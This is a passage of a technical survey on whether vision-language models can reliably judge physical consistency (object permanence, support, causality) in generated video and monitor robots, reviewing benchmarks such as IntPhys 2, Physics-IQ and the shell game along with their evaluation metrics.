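# Can vision-language models oversee physical consistency in generated and robot video?

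## What physical consistency is and what an overseer of it must do

A video is physically consistent when the objects in it behave as they do in the real world: they continue to exist while out of sight, do not pass through one another, and fall when nothing holds them up. Camera footage is automatically consistent, but footage from a video generator (a model that produces video from text, an image or a series of actions) often is not. Anyone who relies on generated footage therefore needs a way to find the errors. Many developers now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Roboticists also use VLMs to watch real robots for failures and danger. A VLM in either role is an overseer, called a judge when it scores generated video and a monitor when it watches a real robot and raises an alarm.

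### How the models handle video

A VLM receives only a limited number of still frames from a video, which software picks in a step called frame sampling. An image encoder cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the frames in order, along with the question, and writes its answer piece by piece.

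Nothing that happens between two sampled frames reaches the language model. *PAI Bench* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, samples two frames a second, so the VLM receives only 16 of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip from Google's Veo 3. A cup that slips off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so its whole fall can fit between two sampled frames. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a labelling agent that scans an overview of the clip, then zooms in at full frame rate where needed. But the agent makes many calls to a commercial model for every video, and the cheaper judge trained on its labels again uses evenly spaced frames.

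An overseer can give a graded score instead of a yes or no. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) has a VLM answer 1 if a clip is physically plausible and 0 if it breaks the laws of physics, then uses the log-probability that the model assigns to "1" as the clip's score. A developer can sort clips by this score or divide them at any chosen threshold.

Most current generators make video by removing noise. The Awomo-WM Team (2026), in *StrucPhysVideo*, describe a typical design. During training, an encoder compresses a real clip into a much smaller block of numbers, the latent z₀. The training code blends the latent with random noise ε:

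z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). A large network receives the blend, the caption and the clip's first frame, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps, holding the first frame fixed, until it reaches a clean latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. Neither training nor generation includes explicit terms for mass, contact or gravity. The training error falls when the output matches real footage, so the network learns physics only as far as it helps produce that match.

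A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene. In this report, it is usually a video generator that takes actions as input. The robot version of *StrucPhysVideo* receives a camera image and fifteen commands a second. Each command contains ten numbers per arm, which encode the arm's position, orientation and gripper target. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a similar commercial system that generates video frame by frame in real time in response to robot commands.

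### The principles

The relevant expectations come from intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how things persist, move, touch and fall that people have without using equations. Six principles cover most of what follows.

| Principle | What it requires | An everyday event that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Objects go on existing when hidden and do not appear or vanish | A mug goes behind a cereal box; someone lifts the box away and the table is empty |
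| Continuity | An object travels along an unbroken path | A ball rolling towards a rug is suddenly on the far side of it |
| Solidity | Two solid objects cannot occupy the same space | A spoon sinks through the closed lid of a jar |
| Contact | Objects push, stop or carry one another by touching (magnets aside) | A drawer slides open while the hand is still short of the handle |
| Support | An object with nothing beneath it or holding it falls | A book slides right off its shelf and hangs in the air |
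| Causality | Effects have causes and come after them | A window shatters before the ball arrives |

Lists of these principles vary a little. According to *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), IntPhys 2, a set of matched possible and impossible events, covers permanence, continuity and solidity and adds immutability. Immutability means that an object does not change its features for no reason. Real errors also tend to break several principles at once. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues gave the generator Runway Gen 3 a scene in which a burning match goes into water. Each frame of the output was photorealistic, but the video showed a candle appearing from nowhere and lighting.

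A violation is an event that could not happen in the real world. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators sensible rules for identifying one. Annotators judge the direction and order of a change but ignore its exact speed, because people can't judge it by everyday intuition. They never fault a video because a cause, such as a heat source, is outside the picture. They treat vanishing objects and objects that pass through each other as fatal violations, and a colour that drifts on an untouched object as a minor one. If the event in the caption never happens, they record "not shown" instead of a violation, because a nearly motionless clip can look plausible while showing nothing. A plausible clip can also fail to follow its prompt. In the tests of *PhysicsLENS* (2026), human raters judged as plausible 47 clips whose prompts stated a property that the picture could not reveal, and 34 of those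 clips did not follow that part of the prompt.

### Three uses for an overseer

Overseers are most often used on generated video. Researchers who compare generators want a ranking, and developers who publish clips or train on them want to discard the bad ones. Filtering often means generating several candidates for one prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino et al., 2026) cites two cases from a physics benchmark scored out of 100. Choosing among eight candidates with a reward model or a ranking raised FLUX 3 [large] from 51.1 to 54.7 and Odyssey 3 Pro from 50.0 to 54.7.

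Ranking tolerates many errors. A judge that misreads three clips in ten at random will still put generators in roughly the right order over several hundred clips, provided its mistakes do not favour one generator. A filter must be right about each clip because its errors do not average out. *PhysLoop* (2026) shows how hard this is, even with a simulation for reference. Its pipeline simulates an event in a physics engine, has a video model refine the picture, and has a language model check the result against the simulation. Three annotators gave 7,500 judgments on a sample of the clips that passed, and 17% of the judgments found that the clip broke its physical specification or had lost the simulated motion.

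The second use is testing a robot policy, the model that chooses a robot's actions from what it observes. Trials on hardware are slow and can break things. Inside a world model, the policy receives a generated frame and picks an action, the world model generates the next frames, and this repeats until the task succeeds or fails. Every physical error in the frames makes the test less reliable. In an example from *StrucPhysVideo*, the commands describe lifting a cup, but the generated cup keeps sliding along the table. An error in the policy's favour would be worse. If the cup jumps into a gripper that missed it, the policy gets credit for a grasp that would have failed. The judge has to flag individual videos and check them against the commands as well as physics.

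Some evidence suggests that improving a video generator's physics helps robots perform tasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator to match real physical motion, then used its learned features to plan robot actions. Average success on two simulated tasks rose from 14.0% to 41.5%. Their training data also included robot interaction videos, so the improvement cannot be attributed to better physics alone.

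A real robot can't break the laws of physics, so a monitor watching one looks for failed tasks and for unsafe events, which risk harm or damage. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests among other things whether an AI agent triggers a protective stop when hardware faults occur or a person comes too close. The monitor must raise an alarm while there is still time to stop the arm. It must also avoid false alarms during long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, or the operators will switch it off.

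### Looking real and obeying physics

The Physics-IQ benchmark, built by Motamed and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that the most realistic video generators are also the most physically accurate, so viewers may not be able to judge physics by eye. The team filmed 66 scenarios, such as a domino chain with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They recorded each scenario twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a caption that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds. Four measures compare its output with the recording: where motion occurs, where and when it occurs, where and how much occurs, and how far the pixels differ. Scores are scaled against the second take, so that two real recordings of the same scenario score 100.

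The best of eight models from 2023 and 2024, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5 for physics, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. To test realism, the same researchers showed the VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and asked which was generated. Sora's clips were the most convincing, despite its having the worst physics score. Gemini picked them out only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 86.9% for one version of the generator Lumiere.

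Eight models are too few to prove that the two properties are unrelated (the correlation was −0.46, with p = .249), and Sora lost points for cutting between shots when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. *PhysLoop* provides newer, cleaner evidence that people can tell the two apart and that a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Its human raters gave the generator Seedance 2.5 an average of 4.29 out of 5 for realism and 3.80 for physical plausibility. They gave raw renders from the physics engine, with no video model to improve the picture, 2.59 for realism and 3.94 for plausibility.

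Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. They rewrote the unclear prompts, removed stray motion from the reference recordings and gave every clip equal weight. These changes noticeably altered the ranking of the six generators they tested. Most recent papers use this version.

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 26.5 | Rädsch and colleagues |
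| Wan2.2, 14B | 32.2 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.1 | Hu and colleagues |
| Seedance 2.5 | 48.1 | *PhysLoop* |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 | O'Mahony and colleagues |
| FLUX 3 [large] | 51.1 | O'Mahony and colleagues |
| Wan2.2, 14B, with keyframes planned by a VLM | 55.0 | O'Mahony and colleagues |

Generators have improved. On the original scoring, the first Sora got 10.0 and Sora 2, in October 2025, got 42.8. But small differences between papers mean little. MiniMax-H3 scores 40.6 in the tests of Zhang and colleagues and 28.1 in *PhysLoop*. With the same original prompts, Sora 2 fell from 40.6 to 15.7 on the verified scoring between October 2025 and April 2026, so a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In the last row of the table, a VLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, planned how each scene should unfold and checked the still images that the generator then had to connect,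 and the score rose by almost 23 points. VLMs evidently have a lot of usable physical knowledge, but this result doesn't show whether they can use it to notice what went wrong in a finished video, which oversight requires.

Physics-IQ also cannot serve as an overseer. It needs a recording of what really happened, and it penalizes a continuation that is plausible but different. Someone filtering clips from arbitrary prompts has no such recording.

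### Measuring an overseer

Suppose a judge gives each clip a violation score from 0 to 10. Five generated clips, each containing a violation, get 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Five real clips get 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0.

AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random violating video as worse than a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There are 25 such pairs here and the judge orders 19 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.76. (For comparison, *PhysicsLENS* reaches 0.72 against human judgments of plausibility by combining VLM answers with measured video signals.)

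The other measures need a threshold. If the judge flags every clip that scores 6 or more, it flags three of the five violations, so its recall, the share of violations that it flags, is 0.6. It also flags one real clip, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Youden's J is the share of real videos that the judge calls realistic minus the share of generated videos that it calls realistic, which here is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A judge that calls every video realistic gets a J of 0, even though it is right about all the real ones. One weakness of J is that accepting a generated clip lowers the score even when the clip has no physical fault.

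Raising the threshold to 9 increases precision to 1 but lowers recall and J to 0.2. The AUROC stays at 0.76 because it depends only on the order of the scores. A judge can therefore be good at telling videos apart and still report very few violations.

Precision also depends on how common violations are, which matters when monitoring a robot that rarely fails. With the threshold back at 6, if only 10 of 1,000 clips contained a violation, the same judge would flag 6 of those 10 along with 198 clean clips, for a precision of 3%.

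The first question is whether VLMs catch violations reliably. Motamed and colleagues declined to use VLMs as judges of physics because they were not yet sensitive enough to violations. *Principia* (2026) reports that most later models performed near chance at telling physically consistent videos from violating ones, and the best reached 67% accuracy. The second question is whether VLMs miss the same errors that generators make. They may, because the two kinds of model increasingly share parts. *StrucPhysVideo* uses a VLM called Qwen3-VL to process its prompts, and Chen and colleagues built their judge from a smaller member of the same family.

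## Object permanence and continuity

The usual test of whether a viewer notices a physical violation comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas et al., 2025) describes this violation-of-expectation method. Psychologists show an infant two scenes that differ in only one event. In both, a ball rolls behind a screen, but it comes out on the far side only in the first. If infants look longer at the second scene, the psychologists infer that it broke an expectation. Infants may also stare at something because it is bright or new, so experimenters usually let them get used to the display first.

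*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro et al., 2018) turned the method into a test for machines, generally known as IntPhys. It works with any system that gives each video a single plausibility score. The test covers object permanence, continuity and the constancy of an object's shape, and its videos come in sets of four. In a typical set, each video starts with one or two objects. A screen rises to hide them, then drops to reveal one or two objects. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos, while in the impossible ones it changes from one to two or from two to one.

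All the frames in the impossible videos also occur, pixel for pixel, in the possible ones. Suppose a system rates how normal the start looks, f, and how normal the end looks, g, and adds the two. Its total for the possible pair is

[f(1) + g(1)] + [f(2) + g(2)]

and its total for the impossible pair is

[f(1) + g(2)] + [f(2) + g(1)]

These are the same number, so the system can't tell the pairs apart however good f and g are. It has to connect the end of the video with the beginning, which means keeping a count of objects it can't see.

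### A ball, a path and a brick

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) keeps this design but uses photorealistic scenes. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it.

| | The ball rolls straight on | The ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

A judge that marks every swerving ball as impossible gets two of the four videos right, and so does one that marks every video with a brick as impossible or one that marks every video as possible. To get all four right, a judge has to consider the brick and the ball's path together. Every IntPhys 2 scene also puts something out of sight for a while, either behind an object or by moving the camera, so the judge has to use information from earlier frames.

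The benchmark has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, split into 60 for calibration, 1,012 in the main set and 344 in a held-out set with private answers. They cover permanence, immutability, continuity and solidity. For comparison, three people rated each video on a four-point scale after watching ten examples of normal behaviour. Their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set and 92.4% on the held-out set.

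The models that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025 did far worse. Some gave a verdict in words, and the researchers measured prediction error (explained below) for the others.

| System | Output used | First IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | not reported | 53.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Verdict | not reported | 52.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Verdict | 55.81 | 52.27 |
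| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict | 56.39 | 55.63 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Prediction error | 59.40 | 53.75 |
| Cosmos, 4B | Prediction error | 85.42 | 49.41 |
| V-JEPA | Prediction error | 98.30 | 53.75 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 87.22 | 57.51 |

Even these figures overstate the models' performance, because each number in the last column is a model's best result from several settings, often about a dozen. Random guessing on 1,012 videos would score within about three points of 50% about 95% of the time. Bordes and colleagues also tried between 10 and 120 frames per video, and most models got worse as the number rose, so sparse frame sampling can't fully explain the poor results.

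VLMs had already failed a similar test. In *GRASP*, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) built 16 simulated scenes covering eight physical concepts and asked models to judge, yes or no, whether the event shown was plausible. Every model scored at or below 50%, while people averaged about 80%.

The open models of 2026 do little better than earlier ones. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them the IntPhys 2 question directly. Qwen3-VL scored 49.9%, Cosmos-Reason-2 50.1%, InternVL3.5 49.9% and LLaVA-OneVision-2 48.0%. When the researchers gave each model a written description of the video and physical rules drawn from similar training examples, the best score rose only to 54.0%. The models received one frame a second, and at least one of them was small, so these scores are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. Nobody seems to have published IntPhys 2 scores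 for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### Current models and the shell game

The nearest substitute is the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps them. No single frame shows where the ball is. In March 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* reported that every VLM tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, performed close to chance. Some models described the shuffling only in general terms. The stronger ones listed the swaps, but their lists named the wrong cups or included swaps that never happened.

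By November, results were more mixed. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on videos of cups and on sequences of still images that show one swap each. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps (video) | Cups, 16 swaps (video) | Shells, 10 swaps (images) | Shells, 50 swaps (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
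| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32% | 42% | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 96% | 34% | 98% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with thinking | 84% | 78% | 99% | 97% |

Thinking, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes the difference here. Each swap σ moves the ball from its previous position, so the final position after n swaps is

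p_n = σ_n(… σ₂(σ₁(p₀)) …)

and nobody can work out a step without the result of the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many such steps before it writes its first word. Ye and colleagues saw the limit directly in a small VLM that they had trained on the game. They fitted simple classifiers to each layer to find where the ball's position became readable. It moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left. A model that writes down the position after each swap can read it back and carry on.

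GPT-6 Sol's errors on video probably come from a second problem, misreading the swaps. It is nearly perfect over 50 swaps when each one comes as a separate image, so it can evidently keep track of them, but it gets only 78% over 16 swaps on video.

Ye and colleagues removed the depth limit by letting each attention layer reuse its own earlier output. Their small model then reached 91% on the 16-swap videos with a one-word answer, but they had trained it on the shell game. The shell game is harder than most oversight tasks, since real objects rarely look identical, and in robot video current VLMs judge persistence better than they judge other physical properties. Still, a VLM that has lost track of a ball can't detect when it reappears under the wrong cup, and VLMs perform worst when asked for a quick yes or no.

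### Verdicts and prediction errors

A model can also take these tests without using words. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, has two parts. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers that describe its content, and a predictor fills in the numbers for parts of the video that it has not received. To run the test, researchers give V-JEPA the first part of a clip, let it predict the encoding of the next part, and compare the prediction ẑ with the encoding z of what really came next:

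surprise = average of |ẑ − z|

V-JEPA passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video than for the matched possible one. Developers now also use prediction error to score generated video.

Garrido and colleagues found that, by this measure, V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, another set of matched videos. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Qwen2-VL which video in such pairs was impossible, and both did little better than an untrained network. This suggested that learning to predict video teaches a model something about objects that learning mostly from text does not.

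The IntPhys 2 results make that hard to defend as a general claim. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98% on IntPhys to 54% on IntPhys 2, level with GPT-4o. What it had learned did not carry over from IntPhys's plain scenes to realistic ones. The predictive models scored even closer to chance when Bordes and colleagues had them score single videos, as people do, instead of comparing matched pairs.

Bordes and colleagues think memory explains much of the drop in performance on IntPhys 2. The benchmark keeps objects hidden for longer than earlier ones, and some of these models handle only 16 frames at a time. At 7.5 frames a second, 16 frames cover about two seconds, so if an object is hidden for three seconds, the frames that showed it have left the model's input before it reappears. Spreading the 16 frames over a longer period keeps the object in the input but makes its motion jerky and harder to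 predict. The moving camera alone doesn't explain the drop, because the models also scored near chance when the camera was still. But IntPhys 2 changed the scenery, the lighting, the camera and how long objects stay hidden all at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

A model may give a correct result for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the image patches and moments in which each violation becomes visible, then compared surprise in those patches with surprise averaged over all the predicted frames. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from cameras worn by small children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The overall score was right for 66 pairs, but in 19 of these the model's error at the site of the violation would have given the wrong answer, so the correct score depended on something elsewhere in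 the picture. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs by the end of training, so this is a reason for caution about individual scores more than a reason to reject the method.

### Where the knowledge is lost

Riochet and colleagues foresaw that a system might do well on a test of prediction error and still fail to connect what it had learned with language. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, tested nine open VLMs for this problem. They averaged the image encoder's output into one vector per video and trained a small classifier to sort possible videos from impossible ones. Then they did the same with the output of the language model's last layer. If the first classifier works and the second doesn't, the encoder's output contained the information but the language model failed to keep it in usable form.

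On GRASP, a classifier on the encoder's output reached 85% for the largest InternVL 2.5, whose own answers were only slightly better than chance. In all nine models, the encoder's output gave better results than the language model's, even when the prompt described what a violation would look like. This suggests that better training of the language model could produce a better judge by recovering knowledge already present in the encoder's output.

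On IntPhys 2, however, both classifiers performed at chance, so Ballout and colleagues found no information that the language model could have lost. They averaged all the frames together, which may partly explain this result, because these videos depend on the order of events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found some signal in models built for video, but its classifiers reached only 55% to 68%. They did about as well on the internal states of video generators as on those of video encoders. On hard scenes, then, the weakness probably begins in the visual part of the system, and a better prompt won't fix that.

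Tracking an object while it is visible is also a different ability from representing it once it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, separated the two in V-JEPA 2. They rendered scenes in which a ball rolls along a row, then removed that row from the encoder's input and had the predictor fill it in. They compared the prediction with the encodings of two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball rolls on and one in which it has vanished. A prediction closer to the first counts as "present".

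In the version of V-JEPA 2 that does best on IntPhys, the prediction was closer to "present" in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in 0% a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the figure averaged 41%, though copying the last visible frame would have scored at least 97%. The loss happens in the predictor. For three and a half seconds after a box closes over the ball, a classifier can still read the contents from the encoder's output at least 91% of the time, but after half a second it finds the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. The result depends somewhat on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as V-JEPA's training does, this version's predictions retained the moving ball for about a second.

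After brief training on scenes of balls in boxes, the predictor predicted the ball in every test scene, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But control versions of the training also raised the score. Training without the hidden-box task raised it to 94.3%, and training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random position in each frame, the opposite of permanence, raised it to 88.7%. So a model can gain several points on IntPhys without representing hidden objects any better.

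V-JEPA 2 is not a VLM, and most of these scenes are simple renderings. But when Xie and Alanwar added a coin to real footage of an open hand, a classifier on the encoder's output detected it 75% to 89% of the time. Once the hand closed, that fell to 56% to 59%, close to guessing. Here the encoder itself lost the object, and the same may well happen when a gripper closes around a small part.

### When the camera turns away

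Video generators have an especially hard time with objects that leave the frame when the camera turns. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 generators on 9,600 videos. In one prompt, a cat on the bedroom floor jumps onto the bed while the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but the generators typically resumed the event where they had left it, with the cat still on the floor. Increasing the size of the open generator Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62. A VLM did part of the scoring, which Lu and colleagues calibrated against 2,547 human verdicts.

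Precise camera control doesn't solve the problem either. *MemoBench* (2026) compares generators that all receive explicit camera instructions, and they differ widely in how well they reproduce objects that return to view. FantasyWorld makes better-looking frames than LingBot-World but is much worse at reproducing those objects.

Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, sort the errors into four kinds. An object may stay in the same place in the frame as the camera turns (frame-locked), disappear for good (lost), come back exactly as it was (frozen), or come back in a state that looks reasonable but doesn't fit what happened in the meantime (impostor).

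The frame-locked error should be the easiest for a judge to detect, because it happens in full view. The others are harder, and some are not violations at all. A cat that is still on the floor when the camera returns may not have jumped, in which case the video fails to follow its prompt but breaks no law of physics. A vase that was falling when the camera turned away, however, can't be hanging at the same height when the camera returns. Likewise, a missing cat may have walked off, which wouldn't explain a missing wardrobe. The frames after the camera returns may all look normal, so to sort these cases correctly, a judge needs information about what was moving, how much time has passed and what the prompt or the robot's commands specified.

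There is little direct evidence on how well VLMs judge object permanence. IntPhys 2 comes closest, since in some of its moving-camera scenes an object goes out of view and then returns. On permanence with a moving camera, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 58.8% at their best settings, while people scored 99.3%. Choi and colleagues argue that scores from VLMs mainly reflect whether a video looks plausible. A VLM that judges this way could easily accept a video in which an object freezes or is replaced by a different one, because each frame can look normal on its own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, considered VLMs too unreliable to judge permanence and had 20 people compare the output of 14 generators instead.

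Models built to track objects do better than general video models, but their accuracy also drops when the camera moves. *iSEE* (2026) describes a model that gives each object its own slot in memory and keeps the slot while the object is hidden. With a fixed camera, it matched the object to the right slot again after 77.5% of gaps longer than four seconds. With a moving camera, this fell to 64.2%, mainly because the encoder found fewer of the objects. The competing models reached 25.4% at most.

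Choi and colleagues measure how far each object moved while out of view, without using a VLM. They use one model to outline the object and another to estimate its distance, then place it in three dimensions. The measured movement must then be compared with an expected one. One of their measures uses the motion specified in the prompt, which a developer checking arbitrary clips may not have. The other assumes that the object kept moving as it had before it left the frame, which is reasonable for a rolling ball but much less so for a cat.

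## Support, stability and causality

An object that stays in view can still behave impossibly, by staying up with nothing to hold it or by moving without a cause. Support is whatever holds an object up, and stability is whether the object will stay up if nobody touches it. Physical causality is what made an event happen. The usual test is counterfactual, so a push caused a fall if the object would not have fallen without it.

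A single frame often shows what an object is resting on, but a model has to predict whether the object will still be there a second later and what would have happened if it hadn't been pushed.

### A block at the edge of a table

Suppose a block 20 centimetres long lies on a table and sticks out over the edge. Gravity acts on the block as if all its mass were at one point, the centre of mass, which in a uniform block is the middle. Let x be the distance of that point from the table's edge, positive if it is out over the floor and negative if it is over the table. Gravity then turns the block about the edge with a torque of

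τ = m g x

where m is the block's mass and g is 9.8 m/s². If x is negative, gravity presses the block onto the table and it stays. If x is positive, the block tips off. A uniform block therefore stays as long as less than half of it overhangs. With an overhang of 8 centimetres, the centre is 2 centimetres inside the edge and the block stays. With 12 centimetres, the centre is 2 centimetres outside and the block falls.

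The two starting pictures look almost the same, and in both of them the block is touching the table. A model that has only learned that objects on tables stay put will get the second one wrong. It also has to take account of everything resting on the block. For two objects, the combined centre of mass is

x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

If a small weight, as heavy as the block, is put on the outer end of the stable block, the weight is 8 centimetres outside the edge and the block's own centre of mass is 2 centimetres inside. Their combined centre of mass is 3 centimetres outside, so both fall. A piece of lead inside the other end would shift the centre of mass inward instead, but a picture of the block wouldn't show it.

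Judging causality requires a second prediction, of what would have happened without the intervention. If a hand pushes the block from 8 to 12 centimetres and it falls, the push caused the fall, because the block would have stayed at 8. No frame shows the block staying there, because the hand pushed it.

### Questions about balance

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same scene, with various objects placed partly over a table's edge. Its other support scenes show an object hitting a row of dominoes and a ball rolling down a ramp towards a block. WorldBench mainly tests video generators, but it also tests ten VLMs with one question about each of 181 videos. The VLMs received nine frames per video, and the questions were either true-or-false or multiple-choice with up to four options.

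| Model | Support | Motion | Object permanence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 67.7% | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.9% | 71.0% | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 57.1% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 46.4% |

(The last column also includes questions about size and perspective.) Upadhyay and colleagues call the overall results only slightly better than chance. They don't give the chance score, which must be between 25% and 50% with this mix of questions. The support scores are very weak evidence because the percentages imply that there were only 28 support questions. Someone guessing at 28 true-or-false questions would score between about 32% and 68% in 95% of attempts. The overall scores also depend heavily on object permanence, which accounts for 84 of the 181 questions.

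*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on three topics from school physics. Its test has 122 four-option questions, so guessing would score about 25%. The centre-of-mass questions show a piece of card hanging from a string while a hand holds it to one side, and ask, for example, which way it will turn when the hand lets go. The card turns until its centre of mass is directly below the string. The lever questions show weights hanging from a beam, with their masses printed on them. The inertia questions show someone whipping a sheet of paper out from under an object.

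GPT-5 scored 70% on centre of mass and 77.5% on inertia. For levers, the text of the paper gives 70% but the results table gives 76.2%. These scores are well above chance, but some may not reflect an understanding of balance. GPT-5's 70% on centre of mass is for real footage, and it scored 35% on simulated versions of the hanging card. Because the physics is the same, much of its success seems to depend on how the scene looks. The lever questions partly test reading, since a model that can read the labels only has to multiply each mass by its distance from the pivot and compare the two sides. Mak and colleagues found that models often misread the labels, or compared the masses without checking whether the objects were on the lever.

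On the inertia questions, six models, including the small Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 95% on whether the object would tip over, but one of the six, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 10% on where the same objects would end up. A model that could predict how the object moves should do reasonably well on both. Scores like these can arise when most of the questions have the same correct answer and a model happens to give that answer most of the time.

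### Scoring well without the video

A model can also work out an answer from the wording of a question. If a question asks what a cook will do after cracking an egg into a bowl, and only one option mentions a whisk, a model can probably answer without the video. In *CausalVQA*, Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had people write questions about first-person videos of cooking, sport and bicycle repair, then gave the questions to a language model without the videos. Each question had five options and came in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and the order changed. The language model got both versions right for about 39% of the questions, and the researchers removed these.

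Without this filter, a model could have scored about 51% on single questions without using the video, by answering that 39% from the text and guessing at the rest. Pure guessing would have scored 20%.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.7% on the 793 questions that remained after further checks, while people scored 84.8%. The gap was widest on questions whose answers were not shown in the video.

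| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 76.0% | 90.6% |
| What will happen next | 45.2% | 83.5% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 49.5% | 76.6% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, which had to answer both versions of a question correctly. No human participant answered both versions, so the human scores appear to count single answers. The stricter rule lowers models' scores by 10 to 12 points, and accounting for this still leaves a large gap on questions about what will happen next. But many of these questions are about people more than physics, such as which way a climber will move, and Foss and colleagues ran Gemini with its thinking turned off. The result, from 2025, is therefore only indirect evidence about how well models judge physics.

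If a benchmark removes the questions that one language model can answer from the text alone, a stronger model could still answer some of the rest. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) solves this with matched videos, as IntPhys 2 does. Each of its 55,000 questions applies to two very similar videos with opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and giving the same answer every time gets none. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model of the time scored 40.2%.

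*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) checks a model's reasoning as well as its answer. For each of more than 3,000 questions, experts drew a diagram showing which events and properties depend on which others, and a metric compares the model's written reasoning with the diagram. The comparison can reveal a right answer with a wrong explanation, but it can't establish that the model used the explanation it wrote.

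### Same positions, different outcomes

Physion++ applies the idea of matched pairs to prediction. In one kind of trial, an object slides across a surface and slows down, which reveals how much friction it has. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects take up new positions. When it opens, the object slides off again as another falls from above. The video stops before they could meet, and the model must predict whether they will touch. Both trials in a pair have the same starting positions in this last part but a different friction, mass or bounciness, and the objects touch in only one of them. The model therefore has to infer the property from the first part of the video.

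Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind* (no relation to PhysicsMind), tested VLMs on 384 of these trials, or 192 pairs. GPT-5.5 answered 58.1% of single trials correctly, compared with 49.0% for random guessing. But it got both trials right in only 22.4% of pairs, while random guessing got 22.9%. (In theory, guessing should get 25%, so the random answers were slightly unlucky.)

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-5.5 was just guessing, but the two scores together rule that out. Since the right answers in a pair are always opposite, a model that gets exactly one of them right must have given the same answer twice. If every response was a clear yes or no, the scores imply these counts:

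| | Both right | Same answer twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 137 | 12 |
| Random guessing | 44 | 100 | 48 |
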